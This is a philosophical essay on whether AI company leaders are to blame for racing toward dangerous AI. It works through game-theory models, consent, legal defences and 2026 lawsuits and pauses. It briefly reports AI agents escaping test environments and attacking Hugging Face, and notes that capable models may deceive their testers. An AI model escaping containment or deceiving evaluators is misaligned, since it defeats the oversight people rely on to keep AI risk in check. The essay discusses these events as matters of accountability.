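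The AI race does not fit this pattern well. A farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on the leaders of AI companies, so any advantage to the farmer has to come from the technology itself. Suppose that someone with 50 years left to live faces an immediate risk of death from AI, and that AI will lengthen their life if they survive. If the risk is 2%, they need about one extra year to keep the same life expectancy. A 10% risk requires about five and a half extra years, and a 25% risk nearly 17. Hansson's condition has to hold for a healthy child as well as for a dying patient, who might reasonably take a gamble that the child should refuse.

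The benefits would also have to reach the people who bear the risk, and nothing now guarantees that they will. Victims could not count on compensation either. Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

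A company leader cannot create a fair system of exchange or hold a world referendum alone. But a leader who has neither form of permission should not act as if the public had agreed. At the least, the leader should publish what the company knows about the danger and not lobby against the institutions that could give or refuse permission.

### What the leaders know

Ignorance is a weak excuse for AI leaders. Several signed the statement about extinction. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and in 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly" at about 25%.

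Nobody knows how large the risk is, but this does not by itself excuse a leader, who may still know that the risk is serious. A demolition crew that has not checked whether a building is empty should not set off the charges, because it does not know whether anyone will die. Averaging over the possibilities does not help the leader's case much. If a leader thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the average is about 10%, the level that Altman has called unacceptable.

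If the uncertainty is too deep for any such numbers to mean anything, as some would object, then the leader has no basis for saying that the risk is small, and presumably none for saying that the expected benefits outweigh it. Häggström thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that present tests can show this, because no set of tests covers every situation and a capable model may deceive its testers.

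Uncertainty is a better excuse when it concerns a leader's own contribution. Amodei's 25% estimate covers the technology as a whole, including what his rivals may do. He could believe it and still not know whether Anthropic adds three percentage points to the danger or removes one. An honest mistake about Anthropic's effect, made after careful inquiry, deserves much less blame.

Sincerely expecting the best outcome does not excuse a person for the risk of the worst, if the person knows that both are possible. Swenson notes that Amodei's estimate also implies a three in four chance that things will go well, and Amodei may sincerely expect that they will. But Beth also sincerely expected to get home, and her chances were probably much better than three in four.

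A company leader who honestly and reasonably believed that the danger was negligible would have an excuse. The belief would need support from evidence, and a leader who stands to make billions by acting on it should check that evidence especially carefully. A leader who thinks the danger is serious but worth accepting is offering a justification rather than an excuse, and needs to explain what entitles the company to accept the danger on everyone's behalf.

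### Two lawsuits against AI companies

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the non-profits rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, citing past incidents and possible future harm, and they quote the companies' leaders' own warnings at length.

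The quotations are good evidence that the leaders knew about the danger, but using them this way could teach other executives to keep quiet, which would leave the public worse informed. If the leaders did anything wrong, it was building the systems, not warning about them. An executive who privately believed the same things, said nothing and built the same systems would be at least as blameworthy, and would also have deceived the public.

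Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His case depends on whether the company could have foreseen this particular attack. He alleges that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to his complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards that it builds into its public models, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it to the company days later.

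OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it is a poor answer to the charge that the problem was foreseeable. If every lab knew that its agents might misbehave, OpenAI had more reason to expect trouble. The later improvements count in the company's favour, but they don't show that its precautions in July were adequate.

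Neither case will settle how much moral blame a leader deserves. Both name companies as defendants, along with the foundation linked to OpenAI, and neither names a chief executive. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) and the Associated Press together report that Bonta wants a court to change OpenAI's practices, take away profits and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. A judge could order all of this without deciding what Altman personally knew, or could reject the case on legal grounds even if Altman had behaved recklessly.

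Florida named Altman personally when it sued OpenAI in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses him of ignoring safety warnings about ChatGPT and its effects on its users, including children. His responsibility for the Hugging Face attack depends on other facts, such as whether anyone told him about the earlier escapes.

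## Whether being caught in a race excuses a leader

A leader who knows about the danger cannot plead ignorance but can still cite the pressure of the race as an excuse. This excuse, the trap argument, depends on three claims: that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, that stopping alone would require a sacrifice without lowering the risk, and that nobody is to blame for declining to make a useless sacrifice.

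### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the leaders prefer. Suppose there are only two companies, with earnings in invented units. If both stop training more powerful models, each earns 6 from its existing products. If both race, each earns 4. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. The risk of catastrophe is zero if neither races, 6% if one does and 8% if both do.

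Suppose also that each leader counts a catastrophe as a loss of 50. Racing alone is then worth 10 minus 6% of 50, which is 7. In each cell of the table, A's result comes first.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | −3, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, −3 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B stops (7 rather than 6) or races (0 rather than −3). The same is true for B, so both race and get 0, although each would have got 6 if both had stopped.

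Now suppose that each leader counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, and nothing else changes.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | −6, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −6 | −4, −4 |

If B races, A still does better by racing, because −4 is better than −6. But if B stops, A now prefers to stop too, because 6 is more than 4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but are each tempted to chase a passing hare.

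The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise from B to stop doesn't help, because A would do best by racing after B stops. The companies need a penalty, and a fine of 2 for racing would be enough to make each prefer stopping if the other stops. In the stag hunt, they need only assurance that the other will stop. With these figures, A should stop if there is at least a 50% chance that B will. Assurance is harder to get when there are more companies. If four rivals decide independently, a leader has to be about 84% sure that each one will stop to be 50% sure that they all will.

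The leaders' own statements fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations cited the companies' wish for assurance about one another as evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, assurance that your rival will stop gives you no reason to stop too. Anthropic's expectation that it would slow down if other developers verifiably did so also fits a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. If the leaders are sincere, they lack trust in one another, and they are wrong to say that racing is better for them whatever the others do.

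Leaders caught in a race may still be right to distrust some of their rivals. One company or government that would keep racing even if the others stopped can keep everyone else racing. In November, Amodei rejected a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

A leader who fears a catastrophe even more may not be in a trap. If A counts it as a loss of 300, stopping while B races is worth −18 and racing alongside B is worth −20, so A should stop whatever B does. Stopping becomes A's better choice once the loss exceeds 200, which is only fifty times what each company earns when both race. Anyone who thinks seriously about the death of everyone on Earth would presumably put the loss much higher. But this result assumes that A's withdrawal lowers the risk from 8% to 6%. If B took over all of A's dangerous work and the risk stayed at 8%, A would do better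 by racing, however terrible the catastrophe. For a leader who greatly fears a catastrophe, the trap argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that stopping alone would not lower the risk.

Even a real prisoner's dilemma is not much of an excuse. A factory owner is in one if dumping waste in a river saves him money whatever the other factories do, but hardly anyone would call him blameless for dumping it. In the invented example, the leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma only because they count a catastrophe as a fairly small loss. If they ought to care more about it, they are partly to blame for the dilemma.

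### What a leader can do short of closing the company

The claim that stopping alone is costly and useless makes it sound as if a leader must either close the company or race at full speed. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading AI startups could in theory slow their progress at any time. At least four steps cost much less than closing:

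- **A public promise.** The leader can promise to slow down if named rivals do, and explain how outsiders could check. If the rivals refuse, the company has lost almost nothing.
- **Support for binding law.** A law that applies to every frontier company slows its rivals too, at least those within the law's reach.
- **Disclosure.** The leader can publish what the company knows about the danger, including its accidents, so that governments and rivals can judge it for themselves.
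- **Slower release.** The company can test its models for longer. In the earlier model of five independent risks, a company that halved its own risk from 2% to 1% would prevent about 74 million expected deaths, even if the other four changed nothing.

Slower release probably hurts a company the most, but a short delay need not ruin it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. By November its newest model topped Artificial Analysis's index. This is only weak evidence about what happens to a company that slows down alone, because the government also made OpenAI delay the full launch of a model.

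Leaders can fairly complain that the law hinders the most useful kind of agreement. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit their output, and that courts usually condemn such agreements without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause could look like such an agreement. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defence. The features that would make a pause trustworthy, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may also deter joint safety testing and information sharing.

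Antitrust risk is a good excuse for not signing a private pact, but it does not excuse doing nothing. Felstead thinks antitrust law poses little threat to a company that pauses on its own, and that the problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop at specified thresholds. A leader who blames antitrust law for the race therefore has a strong reason to lobby for such a statute.

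### Obligations when others do not comply

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic defence of refusing to make useless sacrifices. In *Leviathan* (1651), he held that the laws of nature, which include seeking peace and keeping agreements, always bind us *in foro interno*, meaning that we must want people to follow them. They bind us *in foro externo*, in our conduct, only when we have enough assurance that others will follow them too. Someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and ruin himself.

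Hobbes's argument excuses AI leaders less than it seems to. His first law requires everyone to seek peace as far as they have hope of getting it, and only someone who cannot get it may turn to the methods of war. So a leader who quietly works against a possible agreement breaks this law even if every rival is racing. Hobbes was also excusing people who would otherwise be ruined, and testing a model for another month would not ruin a company. Finally, Hobbes allows us to fight people who are dangerous to us, but most of the people AI companies put at risk have done nothing to threaten those companies.

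More recently, Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that the duty to help people is a joint project. Even when others do not do their share, nobody has to sacrifice more than would be fair if everyone took part. Suppose five neighbours should each give $100 to a family whose house has burned down, and four refuse. On Murphy's view, the fifth still owes $100 but does not have to cover the other $400.

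Suppose a joint pause would cost each AI company $1 billion in delayed sales, while a company that stopped alone would lose $20 billion because its customers would leave for good. On Murphy's view, if rivals refused to pause, a leader would not have to accept the $20 billion loss but would still owe restraint costing up to $1 billion, which could take the form of longer tests and later releases.

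Even this may be too lenient, because Murphy's principle is about helping people, and we do not usually divide up the duty not to endanger them. If four drivers speed past a school, a fifth is not entitled to speed too just because slowing down would make her late. The word "declining" in the trap argument obscures this difference, because it makes a leader who races sound like someone refusing to donate rather than someone building a dangerous system.

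### Duress, necessity and joining freely

The law has two defences for people whose circumstances push them into doing harm. Duress is usually an excuse, for someone who gave in to a threat that we could not expect them to resist, while necessity is usually a justification, for someone who did harm to prevent something worse.

The legal defences of duress and necessity are both narrow. Under the Model Penal Code, which has influenced the criminal law of many American states, duress is a defence only if the threat was of unlawful force and a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted it. The threat of losing a business would not qualify. English courts have generally refused both defences to people charged with murder. In 1884 they convicted Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive.

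Courts are also strict with people who got themselves into the situation. David Sharp joined a gang that robbed post offices, and in one robbery another member shot a sub-postmaster dead. Sharp said that he had wanted to pull out but that one of the others had threatened to blow his head off. In 1987 the Court of Appeal denied him the defence of duress because he had freely joined a gang that he knew might put him under such pressure. In *Hasan* (2005) the House of Lords extended the rule to people who did not foresee the pressure but should have. The Model Penal Code also denies the defence to anyone who recklessly got into a situation where duress was probable, and it limits the defence of necessity for people whose recklessness or negligence caused the emergency.

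Starting a business, unlike joining a gang of robbers, is not wrong in itself, but the reason for the rule still applies to the founders of AI companies. Pressure excuses people best when they had no fair chance to avoid it, and most of the founders had one. Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, the same year he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking AI developers to pause for six months, and announced his own AI company less than four months later. Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, when the race was already under way. He had earlier helped develop OpenAI's first GPT models, work that Carlsmith cites in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* as an example of how Anthropic's researchers have sped up AI progress. Hassabis helped start the race, but he has a better answer to the charge of joining it,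 because it hardly existed when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

A founder who joined to make the race safer has a reason that Sharp lacked, provided that joining did make it safer. Without that reason, founding a company weakens the excuse of pressure but does not remove it, because a person can foresee competition and still be surprised by how fierce it becomes. A professional manager who took over in the middle of the race did not found the company, but knew even more about the pressure when accepting the job.

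Companies can also add to the pressure they are under. Huamani and Chan reported in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, but Anthropic sold shares to the public that autumn. A leader who brings in thousands of new shareholders during a race is responsible for exposing the company to their demand for growth.

Sharp would have risked being shot if he had walked away, whereas a chief executive can resign safely. Resigning would still mean losing money, status and perhaps a life's work, and most of us would blame someone less for refusing to give up that much than for refusing to give up something trivial. But this doesn't excuse a leader from smaller steps, such as publishing an accident report, that don't require giving up a life's work.

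### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Suppose two leaders have the same information and the same fears, and reason in the same way. If one decides to race because the other will, the other will decide the same. Some philosophers conclude that each should choose what they would want everyone who reasons like them to choose. That would mean stopping, because both leaders would rather both stop than both race. Others object that if one leader's choice does not affect the other's, it is at best evidence of what the other will do, and a leader should not stop only because stopping would be a sign that the other will stop too.

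Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder Open Philanthropy to work for Anthropic, replies instead that even someone who accepts the argument from similar agents need not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone. The race may be like a prisoner's dilemma that everyone in it should coordinate to avoid, but some participants, and some who may join later, seem to him determined to continue whatever anyone else does. Their decisions are not correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic cannot expect them to stop because it does.

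This is a good reply to the demand that a company stop regardless of what its rivals do, but it doesn't refute the argument. Suppose that three of five leaders reason alike and the other two will race no matter what. If the three stop, the total risk in the model of independent risks falls from 9.61% to 3.96%, which prevents about 452 million expected deaths. The three cannot use the other two as an excuse to ignore one another. They would have a better excuse if those two would take over most of the abandoned work, or were far more reckless than the rest.

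Carlsmith, who recently joined Anthropic, thinks the technology the company is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway, and that it may become right for Anthropic to drop out of the race even if its competitors don't.

People can also reason as a group without assuming that everyone thinks alike. Anne Schwenkenbecher, in a paper introduced by Campbell and Torpman (2024) in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, distinguishes "I-mode" reasoning, in which I look for my best response to what others will do, from "We-mode" reasoning, in which I ask what we should do together and then work out my part. In the same collection, Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen are more cautious about appeals to cooperation. They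 argue that such appeals require actual influence on other people, and that even then cooperating may not be mandatory if it has realistic downsides. AI leaders can meet the influence requirement more easily because they respond to one another in public.

### The duty to get others to act

If leaders keep racing because they have no assurance that their rivals would stop too, they may have a duty to help create that assurance. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young defended such a duty in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Shoppers, retailers and factory owners all contribute to the system in which sweatshop workers suffer, mostly by following accepted rules. Young argued that they share a responsibility to work with others to change it. In her view, how much we can expect of each person depends on their power over the system, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing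 it, and their ability to organise with others. AI leaders rank near the top on all four.

Young separated this responsibility from blame, which she thought looks backward and makes people defensive. She would criticise people who do nothing, but she would not call them guilty. In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objected that people who have such a duty and keep failing to act on it do become guilty of something. Her objection is especially strong for AI leaders, because a chief executive who wants a slower race can call the other chief executives, while a shopper who does nothing about sweatshops may not know where to start.

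Hindriks (2023), in *When to Start Saving the Planet?*, asks when such a duty begins. If too few people are willing to prevent a shared harm, somebody first has to persuade others, a step he calls activation. Some philosophers think that you have to change your own conduct only once you know that enough others will do the same. Hindriks thinks this can be too late. On his account, you must act if and only if four conditions hold:

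- Your act would make it sufficiently more likely that people will prevent the harm.
- The overall chance of preventing it, if you act, is high enough.
- You have adequate reason to believe both of these things.
- You have no excuse or justification that defeats the obligation.

How likely you must be to succeed before you are obliged to act depends on how bad the harm is and how much you would sacrifice by acting. Parents may stop looking for a teddy bear lost in a shopping centre when they are unlikely to find it, but even a small chance of finding a lost child is enough reason to keep looking. By the same reasoning, a small chance of ending the AI race could oblige a leader to act.

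These conditions do not refute the trap argument by themselves, because a leader can offer the race as an excuse under the last condition. But the leader then has to name a particular step and show that taking it would have required too great a sacrifice. A leader could plausibly say this about closing the company, but not about supporting a law.

Hindriks also explains why conditional offers often fail. A man at a party might urge you to stop driving a gas-guzzling car for fun, though you saw him arrive in an SUV. He says he will give it up once enough other people are willing. His position is coherent, but it is unlikely to persuade you. He would do better to give up the SUV first. Similarly, someone who sees a swimmer drowning may do more to start a human chain by running towards the water than by offering to join one.

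Robert Goodin, whom Hindriks discusses, shows how conditional promises can bind people. Each person has to say both "I will if you will" and "I will if you will if I will". If they say only the first, both can wait forever without breaking their word. Anthropic's statement about slowing down is of the first kind. An AI leader could make such a statement more convincing by slowing down a little straight away, or by naming a date and the rivals whose agreement would be enough. In the stag hunt, either step could raise a rival's confidence above 50%.

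A leader may have a duty to work at getting others to do what they ought to do anyway. Some people will find this unfair, and Hindriks notes that Murphy's theory implies there can be no such duty. The objection is reasonable when neighbours are sharing the cost of a fence, but it is much weaker when billions of lives are at stake and the extra work is mostly attending meetings.

### What the companies did in 2026

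Several leaders tried to change the situation. Axios reported that in July Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter, and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials. In the letter, according to Fortune, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

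In November Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to pace frontier development. Such a law would help in either game because it could provide both penalties and assurance. A leader also gives up little by calling for it, since the law would bind competitors too.

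Anthropic's earlier work in Congress counts against it. In October *Politico* published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating there. Safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite that part.

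A weak bill that passes can do more good than a strong one that fails, so the draft does not prove bad faith. But a leader who says that companies cannot slow down without binding law has a particular duty not to weaken that law in private. By the end of November, Amodei had taken a stronger position, writing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that regulation should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages and strongly agrees with them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

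The companies' international commitments are modest. On 9 November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, together with six countries. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and neither Google nor Meta signed. A company could keep every promise in the document without slowing down. Shared alerts would still provide a little of the assurance that a stag hunt needs, because companies would find out sooner when a rival's systems had gone wrong.

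Some companies have also made their safety policies depend on their rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need, so that it could adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2023). It had pledged to hold back models until it had adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to make commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead.

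These revisions are understandable if a company is the only one holding back, but they make it harder for companies to trust each other. A rival who reads them learns that the company's caution may not last, and so has less reason to be cautious too. A promise to tighten safeguards whenever competitors tighten theirs would be more useful. Anthropic may yet do something like this. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI research in January.

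For some time after the September statements, AI companies showed little sign of slowing down. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that month that no company had said which upcoming models it would delay as a result. Two months after Hassabis endorsed a slower pace, Artificial Analysis found that Google was still releasing models faster and faster.

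In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

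Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This is the best evidence from 2026 that a company can restrain itself without waiting for other companies, and it weakens the claim that a company would lose too much by acting alone.

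A pause in releases still leaves much of the danger in place. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." For instance, a company can use a model it never sells to build a more powerful one. But Anthropic has given its rivals some of the assurance they said they needed. If they don't show restraint too, they will find it harder to blame the race.

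## Taking part in order to make the race safer

A leader who makes the better-with-me argument claims that the company lowers the total risk by being in the race. The leader therefore does not need to cite pressure as an excuse for taking part.

### George and the more zealous chemist

Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate who cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will go on without George, and that the chemist who would otherwise get the job has no such scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

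Glover's weapons scientist could say only that a replacement would do the same work, but George can say that his replacement would do more of it, so refusing the job would leave the world with more weapons. Williams thought a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, would have to tell George to accept. The Pomona College course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) explain that Williams objected mainly to the reasoning, which requires George to give his own commitments no more weight than anybody else's. A person who could do that would not really be committed to anything.

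Williams was defending people against arguments for doing work they hate, but AI leaders are in a different position. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he expected AI to speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. An argument for building AI carefully therefore supports what he already wanted to do. The argument may still be sound, but he has more reason than George to worry that he finds it convincing because he likes the conclusion.

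The laboratory also has only one vacancy, so George keeps the zealot out by taking it. A new AI company does not displace a competitor in this way, and OpenAI stayed in the race after Amodei and his colleagues left it to found Anthropic. Suppose four companies each run an independent 2% risk of killing everyone, and a more careful company runs a 1% risk. If the careful company replaced a fifth company that ran a 2% risk, the total risk would fall from 9.61% to 8.69%. If it joined the four without replacing anyone, the total would rise from 7.76% to 8.69%, even though it ran half the risk that each of the others did.

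The total risk can keep rising even if each new company is much safer than the last. If the first runs a 2% risk, the second 1% and the third 0.5%, the total goes from 2% to almost 3.5%. TIME noted in a profile of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that his company, Safe Superintelligence, was at least the third, after OpenAI and Anthropic, founded by industry insiders who believed they could build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) more safely than their competitors. At the time of the profile, the race had only sped up with each new entrant.

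A careful company can still lower the total risk by making its rivals more careful too, and the defence of taking part depends on whether it does.

### The conditions of a lesser-evil argument

A lesser-evil argument defends an act that would normally be wrong by showing that every alternative is worse. For the leader of an AI company, it succeeds only if four conditions hold:

- Other companies would build dangerous AI even if this one stayed out.
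- The company lowers the total risk, after counting the danger it adds itself.
- The leader could not do as much good in a less dangerous way, such as by funding safety research outside the race or campaigning for a law.
- The leader takes part for this reason, and stops when the other conditions no longer hold.

Gardner's arms dealer failed the last condition, because he did not sell arms in order to prevent his competitors' sales.

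Some critics think that no argument of this kind could make it permissible to build something that might kill everyone. If several gangs are planning to murder a man, they argue, it is wrong to join in with a plan of your own just because yours is less likely to succeed. This is a good reply to a company that only adds a smaller danger to the existing ones, which still increases the total danger, but it is a weaker reply to a company that makes its rivals safer. An undercover police officer who joins one of the gangs in order to ruin all the plots may be doing the right thing.

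Lesser-evil arguments are hardest to accept when they are used to justify sacrificing some people for others, as when a surgeon kills one patient and uses his organs to save two. A company that lowers the total risk of extinction improves everyone's chances, including those of the people it endangers. It is more like a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on an unconscious patient because she will probably die without it. But the surgeon may operate without permission only because the patient cannot respond. Members of the public can say whether they accept the risk, and a company's leader can at least tell them the odds and support the institutions that could refuse on their behalf.

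### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. His post argues that taking part can make the race safer, and it is unusually frank about the danger. He gives advanced AI a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify that risk, so only the prospect that somebody else will build superintelligence could justify trying to build it. He also thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this.

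He still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. A frontier company is well placed to study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, publish what it learns, show that careful practices are workable, and support regulation or a pause. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefits outweigh the harm it does by speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that this comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise do, and he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be.

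Carlsmith also says he is wary of relying on good actions that would cost the company a lot of money. This is a large concession. Publishing research is cheap for a frontier company, but delaying a model while a rival releases one is expensive and may lower the risk most.

His decision does not depend on Anthropic doing more good than harm, because he thinks a person can do good inside an institution that is harmful overall. That is plausible for someone who works only on making a model behave well, but a chief executive cannot make the same argument, because a chief executive decides what the whole company does.

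One reader said the post sounded like a full justification for not working at Anthropic and ignored the option of opposing the company, for instance by working for an international treaty. Carlsmith had partly answered this. He supports efforts to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely, but thinks some people should also work on safety in case those efforts fail. He also thinks insiders can promote restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

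Carlsmith partly agrees with the critics who say that no company may build superintelligence. He writes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any of them to try. The critics think a company should stop even while the world allows it to continue, but Carlsmith doesn't think it follows that Anthropic should shut down alone, partly because some of its rivals would continue regardless.

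Other critics charge Anthropic with weakening its commitments. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors came away thinking the company had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it now does. If it did break such a promise, he thinks that is a reason to doubt its other promises. But he points out that Anthropic took costly steps to hold back in the past, which suggests that its reluctance was real even if it did not last. He also thinks it was bad that Anthropic had departing staff sign secret agreements not to disparage it, a practice it has since ended. Three months before Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, he wrote that its earlier changes to the policy might have been reasonable, but that they showed how little one can rely on voluntary policies as competition increases.

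These charges matter to the defence even if each change was reasonable when Anthropic made it. A company that hopes to improve its rivals by example has to keep to its standards when they pressure it, because otherwise they learn that such standards are temporary.

### How much safer the rivals would have to become

The model of independent risks shows how large the effect on rivals has to be. Let *s* be the fifth company's own risk and *r* the risk that each of the four rivals runs once the fifth has influenced them. Without the fifth company, the chance that everyone survives is 0.98⁴. The fifth company lowers the total risk only if

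(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)⁴ > 0.98⁴

If the fifth company runs the same 2% risk as the others, this simplifies to (1 − *r*)⁴ > 0.98³, so *r* must be below about 1.5%. The company's presence must cut the risk from each rival by about a quarter to make up for the risk it adds. The table gives the break-even point for other values of *s*.

| The company's own risk | Each rival's risk must fall from 2% to below |
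|---|---|
| 3% | 1.25% |
| 2% | 1.50% |
| 1% | 1.75% |
| 0.5% | 1.88% |

A company can therefore make all its rivals safer and still make the world more dangerous. If a company with a 2% risk persuades each rival to cut its risk to 1.8%, the total risk is 8.87%. That is 1.1 percentage points higher than if the company had never existed, or about 88 million more expected deaths. If it instead persuades each rival to cut its risk to 1%, the total falls to 5.86%, and the company prevents about 152 million expected deaths.

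A leader who is unsure whether joining would make the race safer needs more than an even chance that it would. Suppose the company's example might cut each rival's risk to 1.2%, but the extra competition might instead raise it to 2.4%. Compared with the company staying out, the total risk is 1.1 percentage points lower in the good case and 3.3 points higher in the bad case. Joining therefore lowers the expected risk only if the leader is more than about 74% sure of the good case.

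The answer also depends on what the company's staff would otherwise have done, as Carlsmith recognises. If they would have cut each rival's risk to 1.9% by working on safety outside the race, the company has to get that risk below 1.4%. If they would have stayed at a rival and made that rival more dangerous, the company doesn't have to reduce rivals' risk as much.

The test is much easier to pass if the companies share their risks. If they share them fully, a fifth company adds no danger of its own, and any improvement it makes to the common method lowers the total risk. This is the strongest argument for a company that does safety research on frontier models and publishes it. But such a company cannot consistently assume shared risks when counting the good its research does and also claim credit for running safer systems than everyone else.

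### Evidence about the effect on rivals

Amodei calls his company's strategy a race to the top. In November he explained one way it works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

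Anyone who wanted to check whether this makes the race safer could look for several things. These would support the defence:

- Rivals adopt a safety practice because the company did, and would not have adopted it anyway after a new law or an accident of their own.
- The practice reduces something dangerous, such as how often AI agents escape from tests.
- The company keeps to the practice when it loses money by doing so.

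These would count against it:

- Rivals train or release models sooner because of the company's own models.
- The company relaxes its standards when competitors press ahead.
- Its systems have the same kinds of accident as everyone else's.
- It could have had much the same influence without being at the frontier.

The recruits are evidence that rivals take an interest, but they don't show that the rivals' risk has fallen by a quarter. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and its decision in November to pause the release of new advanced models fits that description. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

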